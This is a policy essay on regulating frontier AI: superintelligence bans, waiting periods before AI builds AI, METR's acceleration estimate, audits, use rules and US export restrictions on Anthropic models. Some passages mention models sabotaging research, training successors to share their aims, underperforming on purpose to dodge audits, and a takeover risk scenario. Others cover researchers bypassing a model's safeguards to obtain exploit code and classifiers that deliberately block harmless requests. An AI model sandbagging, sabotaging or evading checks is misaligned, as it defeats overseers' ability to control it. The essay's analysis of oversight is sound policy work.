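Some legislators want to ban AI above a certain level of ability. On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently forbid anyone to build or deploy superintelligence in the United States. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. It therefore matters whether a developer or regulator could recognise such a system before it is built.

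The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of superintelligence during September. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. By the time they introduced the bill, they were describing an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A system also qualifies if it could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

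Neither part of the definition gives a regulator something to measure before a system exists. To apply the first part, the regulator would need a list of domains, a test for each and a decision about which humans to compare with. On a list of 100 domains, a model might beat the median professional in 60 and the best specialist in only 10, so it would be illegal only under the first comparison. For the second part, no safe test could show directly that a system is able to disempower humanity, so the regulator would have to infer it from lesser abilities.

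The bill tries to deal with this by also banning systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, the first of which is the capacity to automate or "greatly accelerate" AI research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that others include the capacity to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of them, including inside a company.

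These traits are easier to test for than superintelligence, but they cover many more systems. The bill's sponsors said in September that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Reason, a libertarian magazine, concludes that the bill would outlaw systems that leading laboratories already run. That seems right from the quoted wording, because it sets no minimum level for most of the traits and chatbots have been able to deceive people for years. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems, but to apply it that way, a regulator would need a narrower list of traits or a score for each one.

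The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Roughly, a person is reckless if they know of a serious risk and go ahead anyway. A developer's forecast that a run might produce a listed trait could become evidence against its staff. This might discourage companies from making forecasts or writing them down. A law could avoid this by protecting developers who report such forecasts to the regulator and wait for an answer.

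One part of the bill relies on compute and would work before a system exists. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that work on advanced AI would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its rules, and that the sponsors' summary defines advanced systems as those trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. A regulator can apply that threshold to a planned run. After the pause, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. The plans could include forecasts of a model's abilities, but the department would have to judge those forecasts with the same uncertain methods that developers use now.

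The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), although several employees of leading AI companies support it. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank ITIF, called a ban on AI advances "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but wanted a more measured approach.

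A British bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted and the MP Alex Sobel introduced in September, defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can displace, subvert or otherwise defeat the human authorities. That is no easier to test than the American definition, but the bill's "precursors" are easier to check than the American ones. They are the resources and inputs that someone could use to build such a system, as Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains. If those include chips and large training runs, a British regulator could count them in advance, whereas an American one would have to wait for a model to show a forbidden trait.

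## Limits on using AI to build more capable AI

Leading companies already use models that can automate AI research, the first trait on Sanders and Casar's list. Instead of banning such models, a government could restrict their use in developing stronger ones. Customers could keep the chatbots and coding agents they have, which would suit Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, who want to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. Compliance would be hard to check, because companies develop models internally and outsiders have little legal right to inspect that work.

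### From research assistant to self-improvement

Automated AI research means using AI models to develop AI, for example by having them write training code, run experiments and analyse the results. At present people direct most of this work. In full recursive self-improvement, a model would design and train its successor with no human involvement, and the successor would then do the same. Amodei says today's models can't do this but may be able to in the near future. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he calls it "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". It also reports that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's systems.

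One danger is that if each model shortens the time needed to build the next, people have less time to study a new model before it helps develop another. The AI Futures Project also worries that models could become able to sabotage AI research or to train a successor to share their own aims. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* accepts that full recursive self-improvement might make people more likely to lose control of AI systems.

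A company can use a new model to help develop its successor as soon as training ends, long before releasing it to customers. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released by early November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These models produced much of the recent acceleration in its research. A rule that applied only at public release would not have affected that work, which is why some people consider internal use the most important use to control.

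### METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff reviewed internal data and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

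The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

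METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, far more than the doubling METR estimates. The two figures could both be right. If half of a project's time is spent on work that AI makes 12 times faster and half on waiting for experiments it can't speed up, the project goes only about 1.8 times faster. But people are also poor judges of their own productivity. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and found that a staff survey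 provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

Outsiders can't fully check the new estimate either. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could say only that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

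The estimate is still stronger evidence than a company's own account, because METR took no payment from Anthropic and its staff had not expected to find much acceleration. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* in the newsletter thezvi. It is less certain that the pace will keep increasing. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more data.

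### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's proposals became stricter during 2026. In June he wanted mandatory tests for several dangers, including automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By September he was arguing that companies had to slow down. He wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, but he thought an extra year or two studying today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

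His essay of 30 November proposed a speed limit under which a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with markedly greater capabilities to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait considerably. He compared the delay to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running out of control.

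Suppose the first model takes 12 months to build, and each model halves the time needed to build the next. The table shows when each model would be finished if developers could not start work on it until the previous model's waiting period had ended.

| Model | No wait | 14 days | 90 days | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 12 | Month 12 | Month 12 | Month 12 |
| Second | Month 18 | Month 18.5 | Month 21 | Month 27 |
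| Third | Month 21 | Month 22 | Month 27 | Month 39 |
| Fourth | Month 22.5 | Month 24 | Month 31.5 | Month 49.5 |
| Fifth | Month 23.3 | Month 25 | Month 35.3 | Month 59.3 |

A 90-day wait would lengthen the gap between the fourth and fifth models from three weeks to almost four months, and every later gap would be at least three months. The example exaggerates the delay, because in practice people and older models would keep working during the wait. But their work would matter less as the newest model became more capable relative to them.

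Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait that begins when it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, staff may use the model for safety and security research once the company has cleared it for internal use, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei says that even a short delay prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

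The three unreleased models show how much the length of the wait matters. The first finished training in July, the second in August or September, and the third in September or October. If the first finished on 31 July, a 14-day wait would have ended on 14 August, leaving time for it to help with both of the others. A 90-day wait would have ended on 29 October, probably too late for it to help with either.

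Amodei's other four principles would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would have to assess risks before they train a new frontier model and before they use it internally, as well as before release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency or an approved outside body would test and audit models. The authorities could block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, if it posed an unacceptable risk.
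- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access close to an employee's.
- Models that reached set levels of ability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security, and the authorities could stop the training or deployment of any that did not.

These powers would cover much of what a waiting period leaves out. The last principle could hold a model back until the company fixed its safeguards, whereas a 90-day delay, unless the agency extends it, ends whether or not anyone has found a problem. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) lists biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security as the main subjects of the tests.

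None of the five principles caps training compute. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute, which supports leaving out such a cap. A perplexity limit would work better than a compute cap on pre-training but would miss gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls prediction error an excellent research tool but says it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Capability thresholds also have a weakness, because they rely on tests that models increasingly recognise.

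### Rationing compute or requiring older models

The AI Futures Project published its alternatives about a week after the *Pacing the Frontier* letter and called them tentative. The simplest is a temporary pause, which a government could impose by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. But a company could stockpile training data before the pause, and its engineers could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently.

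A less drastic version would reserve at least 70 per cent of a company's compute for outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 per cent for improving capabilities. A company with 100,000 chips could use 5,000 of them for all its capabilities experiments, training and AI systems doing research. Because the limit is a percentage, a company that grew to a million chips could use 50,000. Regulators would have to raise the minimums to keep that number from growing.

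The project modelled the effect of introducing these minimums when AI fully automates software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. It assumed that published safety research would improve capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of compute would, so the effect is the same as leaving 10 per cent for capabilities. In the model, most of the time gained comes while AI systems are still relatively weak.

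The other main option would let companies use an AI model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The forecasting model projects faster progress at lower levels of capability, and slower progress at higher ones, than under the compute minimums. This is closer to the project's main goal of slowing down late in the process, when AI systems can help more with safety.

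Companies would keep all their compute, so the rule's effect depends on how quickly models improve. It hinders companies little when progress is slow, but when progress is fast, a nine-month-old model is a much worse researcher than a new one. At the pace METR measured, nine months of progress equals about 17 months at the old rate. Under the rule, Anthropic could not have used its July model for AI research until April 2027.

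The rule would also encourage companies to release models before using them in their own research, because they could still earn money from customers during the nine-month wait. Outsiders would then have a chance to find a model's faults first. Amodei's 90-day waiting period is less likely to have this effect, since a company might keep a model private for that long anyway.

### What an auditor would need to see

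Compliance with these rules can't be checked from outside a data center, because satellite images and power readings don't show whether a model is doing AI research or answering customers. An auditor needs the company's records, and each rule requires different ones.

| Rule | What the auditor must establish | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | When training ended, whether the model is markedly stronger, and what staff use it for | Exempting safety work |
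| Minimum shares of compute | How much went to outside customers, and whether the company published its safety work | Customers who send back training data |
| Models at least nine months old | The age of each model, and which tasks count as AI research | Drawing the line around AI research |

A model's age can be hard to determine because post-training often has no obvious end. A law would have to decide whether another week of reinforcement learning turned an old model into a new one. If so, even small safety fixes would reset the model's age. Otherwise, a company could keep improving an old model and use the improved version immediately.

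Companies could also exploit the phrase "markedly stronger". Suppose the law defined it as a gain of ten points on a capability index over the previous model. A company could build four models, each nine points better than the last, and gain 36 points without waiting. Comparing each new model with the last one that completed a waiting period would prevent this. Companies might also train their models to do badly on tests of AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by fine-tuning the models on AI research tasks and having other AI systems search the company's work for signs of it.

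An auditor has to know what the model is doing. To find out, the auditor needs records of which model handled each task, what staff asked it to do and what it did, and enough technical knowledge to interpret them. For example, an agent that repairs a data-loading program may be helping to train the next model or to serve existing customers. In the project's view, auditors could learn to classify this work after some trial and error. AI systems could do much of the work of reading these records, and a company could protect its secrets by erasing an AI auditor's memory afterwards.

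METR's assessment suggests how much access this would take. METR saw unreleased models' scores, figures on training efficiency, Anthropic's spending on running AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI did on its own. Even so, the work took 11 weeks, nearly as long as a 90-day waiting period, and produced an estimate ranging from 1.3 to 3. Checking a waiting period is a narrower job than measuring the pace of research, but an auditor would have to do it continuously, with access to records of individual tasks. Anthropic's redactions limited what the public could read, but a law could require companies to show a regulator the full evidence in confidence.

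Rules that exempt safety research are hard to apply because that research often improves capabilities too. For example, a program that catches a model cheating on coding tests makes the model more honest, but it also gives reinforcement learning a more accurate score, which can make the model a better programmer. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities work, and says a regulator who knows less than the company will find it very difficult to separate them.

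Compulsory publication is meant to make that judgement unnecessary. A company would have little reason to use its safety allocation to improve capabilities, because it would pay the whole cost of the computing and then have to share the results with its competitors. The auditor would mainly need to check that the company had published the work.

The rule could also make safety research less useful. Companies might keep their best models and methods out of these experiments to avoid revealing them, so the findings might not apply to the systems that matter most. The project would therefore start with a small share, such as 5 per cent, and allow companies to withhold code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask auditors for further exceptions, but any progress in capabilities would have to be public. If this worked, the share would rise to 25 per cent.

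Publication removes a company's private advantage but not the progress itself, and it gives every competitor, including those abroad, access to whatever it reveals. For this reason, published safety research counts as a contribution to capabilities in the project's model. By contrast, the exemption in Amodei's plan would let a company keep its safety work secret, but an evaluator would have to decide whether it really was safety work.

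### Objections from both directions

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length without addressing how to control the officials who would have the power to stop it. Like Sacks, he also thinks costly rules would help large companies keep competitors out.

The second complaint applies more to audits and risk assessments than to the waiting period, which would first affect whichever company had the strongest model. A start-up that builds video tools on someone else's model would not have to wait. But a new company approaching the frontier would need to pay for evaluators and keep detailed records before it earned as much as the leaders. Le Pogam's worry about officials is more convincing. A fixed 90-day wait leaves little room for favouritism, but officials with the power to extend it could use that power against one company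 and not another. Shares of compute are harder to abuse in this way, because the same percentages would apply to everyone.

Competition with China is the most common reason for rejecting any American limit. Amodei says that US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he opposes a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. The AI Futures Project estimates the lead at four to eight months, but it thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American methods. If American companies advanced more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal.

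These estimates leave room for a slowdown of months, but not of many years. The project's members accept that a purely American rule could gain at most about a year, and want an international agreement to replace it. Even a well-run American system might leave a great deal of danger. In an example with invented figures that the members consider plausible, development at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulating each company's risk directly cuts this to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead.

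People who expect recursive self-improvement to be slow may see little point in these rules, because banning new models from research for three or nine months would barely delay anything if the models speed it up only slightly. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage, since the nine-month rule would do little harm if the sceptics were right and have the most effect if they were wrong. That is true of the delay, but companies would still have to pay for audits and expose their secrets. The compute minimums would burden companies either way, since they would take chips away from research from the first day.

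Other critics think the proposals are too weak. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, from the newsletter thezvi, supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could write a requirement that is hard for a determined company to game. Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 alongside a separate policy of its own. The big companies already test their models and let outsiders test them, so a law requiring this would change little unless a bad result had consequences. Amodei's plan does give the authorities power to stop a model, so the strength of the law would depend on their standards and their willingness to enforce them.

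The same criticism applies to the length of the wait. Anthropic's 14 days would allow a chain of up to 26 models a year, each helping to build the next, if training took almost no time. A 90-day wait would allow four, and the nine-month rule little more than one. Amodei chose his figures as a starting point, and nobody has shown that people can learn enough about a new model in 90 days to trust it to build another. METR needed almost 90 days to estimate how much faster Anthropic was moving.

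A voluntary wait also puts the company that adopts it at a disadvantage. Google executive Logan Kilpatrick said in September that his company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, and Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Because of this disadvantage, Amodei wants a law that would set a national minimum and, in most areas, let states go further. Companies that followed the law would still be liable for harm caused by their negligence.

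## Limits on release, access and use

A waiting period limits what a company does with its own model. Governments can add three kinds of rule for making the model available to other people. A release rule controls whether and when the model may leave the company. An access rule controls who may have it, for example only vetted security firms. A use rule controls what people may do with it, for example by forbidding employers to use it to read workers' emotions.

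Who can observe compliance depends on the rule and on whether the company hosts the model or publishes its weights.

| Rule | Observers if the company hosts the model | Observers if the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Anyone, because a launch is public | Anyone, but too late to reverse it |
| Access | The company, from its account records | Almost nobody |
| Use | The company, from its logs, and the regulator of the activity | The regulator of the activity, if the use leaves a trace |

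A company must keep its logs to be able to search them for forbidden uses. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it began to require 30-day retention of customer data to investigate misuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* acknowledges that this puts the company at a real disadvantage with customers.

Logs also don't record what happens after the model replies. A request to rank 50 job applications looks much the same whether it comes from an employer or from a student doing an exercise. A labour inspector can ask the employer how it chose its staff, whichever model it used.

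### The case for regulating uses

Some researchers would regulate what people do with AI and mostly leave the models alone, on the grounds that harm depends on context. Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, compare careful drivers taking large pickup trucks through a city at 10 miles an hour with teenagers driving small Fiats at 90. The Fiats are more dangerous despite their smaller engines, and traffic law gives both vehicles the same speed limit. Similarly, a model trained mainly on records from North American hospitals might work well there but give unreliable results in a rural African clinic, and the amount of compute used to train it would not reveal the problem.

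Small models can do serious harm. Models far below the compute thresholds in current laws produce biased decisions, invented facts and disinformation. A weak model used to help decide who gets medical treatment could hurt more people than a powerful model that is never released.

Much of the necessary law already exists, along with agencies to enforce it. An employer that discriminates illegally is still liable if it used software to make the decision. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told the attorney general to prioritise enforcing existing criminal laws against people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecutors can apply those laws without deciding what counts as a frontier model.

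Rules on how models are used also avoid restricting research. Frazier and Reddie worry that strict compute thresholds could hold back large models for climate science, materials science and public health, even though these models might bring great benefits with little added risk.

In addition to use rules, they would keep compute as a possible trigger for closer scrutiny, and they want developers to disclose information about their training data. An industry body or a government centre could then rate each model's suitability for particular jobs, much as video games carry age ratings. This would help a hospital choose a model but would do little to stop hackers, who would ignore the ratings.

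### The EU's prohibited and high-risk uses

The European Union's AI Act has the most developed rules on use. Parts of the act classify AI systems by their purpose. Frazier and Reddie criticise the act for treating compute as a proxy for risk, but their criticism applies only to its separate rules for general-purpose models.

| Category | Examples | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work or school, scraping images to build face databases | In force since 2 February 2025 |
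| High-risk uses listed in the act | Hiring, marking exams, credit scoring, border control | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Medical devices, toys | Postponed from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

A company that breaks a prohibition can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Some prohibitions have exceptions. For instance, employers may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons.

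High-risk uses will stay legal under certain conditions. The developer of a hiring system will have to assess its risks, check the quality of its data, design it so that a person can oversee it and build in automatic logging. Employers will have to keep those logs for at least six months. A regulator investigating a complaint can then examine how the system treated applicants, which is much easier than predicting its effects from the training run.

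The same general model can fall under different rules depending on what it is used for. A restaurant that uses a chatbot to write menus has none of the duties attached to high-risk systems, while a company that turns the same chatbot into a hiring tool takes on the duties of the provider of a high-risk system.

The postponements show a practical weakness of this approach. Each high-risk use needs technical standards and a competent regulator, and the standards were not ready in time. More than two years after the act became law, an employer that uses AI to reject job applicants is still not bound by the act's duties for high-risk uses, although discrimination and data protection laws apply.

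### What use rules leave out

The AI Act exempts research and testing that take place before a system goes on the market. This protects research, but theft, internal use to build a stronger model and incidents like the Hugging Face hack can happen at that stage. Rules about hiring or medicine do not address these risks, so the EU relies on its separate duties for general-purpose models.

General models also have too many uses for a regulator to assess one by one. Companies that host their models try to automate some of this assessment. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. But harmful and harmless requests can look alike, since finding a flaw in a program is the first step both in repairing it and in attacking it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks many probably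 harmless requests so that it misses fewer harmful ones.

Because most users are honest, this caution can mean blocking far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier blocks 99 per cent of harmful requests and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would stop 99 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who runs the model can leave out the safety classifiers and fine-tune it to stop refusing requests. The developer can't recall the copies, so a release rule has to work before publication. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that government reviews should therefore consider how a company plans to release a model, including whether it will publish the weights. A regulator could also require several months of hosted access before a company publishes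 the weights, which would give people time to find dangerous abilities while the company could still switch the model off.

Open weights have advantages that such a rule would delay or remove. Outsiders can study the model closely, and a hospital can run it without sending patient records to another company. Customers also keep their access if the developer or its government later decides to withdraw it. Users of Anthropic's strongest models lost access after such a decision in June 2026.

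### The restrictions on Mythos and Fable 5

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected partners, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The US government was already testing some models before release. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early access to their models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated the agreements they had had with CAISI since 2024.

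Trump's June order set up a more formal but still voluntary process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom the government would help choose. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

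On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners for defensive security work.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A law firm's analysis in the National Law Review, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes this as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

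The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic then tested other models and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, an attacker did not need Fable for this task. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that result, but the government gave no details of its concern in its letter.

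On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable. Anthropic restored Fable the next day, 19 days after switching it off. It had added a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on future releases and to report malicious activity (described in Reuters, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). He also said publicly that the two sides had worked closely to analyse and approve Fable (Gold 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

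The episode showed that a government can shut down a hosted model quickly, because one company controls every copy that customers use. The government was much less effective at separating users by nationality, since American customers lost access too. Anthropic could build a nationality check for future restrictions, but would have to collect identity documents from a huge number of people. Business customers would also have to check which of their employees and automated tools could send requests to the model.

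The directive's legal basis was also uncertain. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to apply this rule to a hosted model, because users see only its answers, not its weights or code. The Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The directive also cited a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to nearly all foreigners. A company challenged the directive in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

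### From voluntary review to approval

OpenAI soon faced a similar restriction without a formal order. On 26 June, at the government's request, it limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but objected to "the idea of the government picking the customers". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

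*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the review is now voluntary in name only, because companies have seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank, which is often critical of Trump, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It worries mainly that officials could use secret standards to favour one company, or give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. It notes that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over the company's military contracts.

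The government's supporters can reply that a president needs some way to act quickly when a model is dangerous, and many of the critics agree. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. An article in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing by executive order without an existing statute to rely on or a new one from Congress.

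The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August, but according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) it was still unpublished on 13 October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. They can see whether a company has released a model, but they cannot check whether officials apply the same standard to each company.

Access remained restricted in the autumn. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners on 1 September, and told the UK's AI Security Institute that no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the White House asked both companies to withhold other new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. Such a restriction may protect an American lead, but it also delays independent testing by one of the few government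 bodies equipped to do it.

On 29 September Trump took a lighter approach and signed what he called a "self-policing" accord with six companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the accord with the government scrutiny he had ordered in June.

### How distillation gets round access rules

Keeping a model's weights private does not stop other developers from copying some of its abilities. They can send the model many questions and train their own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The resulting model is usually weaker than the original, but it costs much less to develop and is outside the original company's control.

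In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (Benin Web TV, *IA : Washington accuse six groupes chinois de « distillation » industrielle*, 2026). That averages about 667 exchanges per account, or 11 a day if spread over two months, which is no more than an ordinary customer might make. Anthropic would therefore have to connect many accounts to notice the pattern.

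Compute limits would not necessarily catch distillation either. If each of the 16 million answers were 1,000 tokens long, the total would be 1.6 × 10¹⁰ tokens. Training a model with 10¹¹ active parameters on all of them once would take

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.6 × 10¹⁰ = 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP

This is less than a tenth of the 10²³ FLOP that MIRI's draft treaty would allow for further training of an existing model.

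In a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three that Anthropic had accused. The agencies described distillation as central to several of the companies' development strategies and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

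ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) summarises the methods the agencies described. The companies allegedly sent requests through several cloud platforms and resellers to hide their origin, used intermediaries known as "transfer stations" to get round geographical restrictions, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. They also tried to extract the models' hidden reasoning, which can be more useful for training than the final answer alone. The same intermediaries could help a foreign user get past a nationality check like the one the Fable directive would have required.

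China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless in a reply translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere. It accused Washington of a double standard, because American developers have disclosed using it on Chinese models. It also accused the security agencies of intervening in ordinary commerce to protect private companies, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese firms.

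The two governments agree that distillation can be legitimate. The American agencies accept it when the owner of the original model has given permission, and object to false accounts, evasion and broken terms of use. No court has ruled on the accusations. Even if distillation is common practice, as the ministry says, these companies may still have used fraudulent accounts.

AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Chinese companies "can never get ahead of us" by distilling American models. A company that copies another may well remain behind it, although it can combine distillation with its own research. This is somewhat reassuring if the aim is to preserve an American lead, but much less so if the aim is to keep a dangerous ability out of many hands, because a slightly weaker copy could still have that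 ability and its owner could publish the weights.

The agencies advised American companies to look for unusual accounts, share information about them and subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers to make those answers less useful for training. But a company that suspected the wrong customer would be giving an honest user worse answers without saying so. Limiting a model to a few vetted organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos, makes distillation easier to detect because there are fewer accounts to watch, but it also denies the model to nearly everyone who would have used it safely.

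## Regulating companies, researchers and research

Rules on release and access have to define which models they cover, which is hard because developers constantly revise, combine and copy models. Entity-based regulation avoids this problem by applying to the company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that US law should cover the large firms at the frontier, whatever they train or release. It counts five to ten such firms in the United States.

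### The billion-dollar trigger

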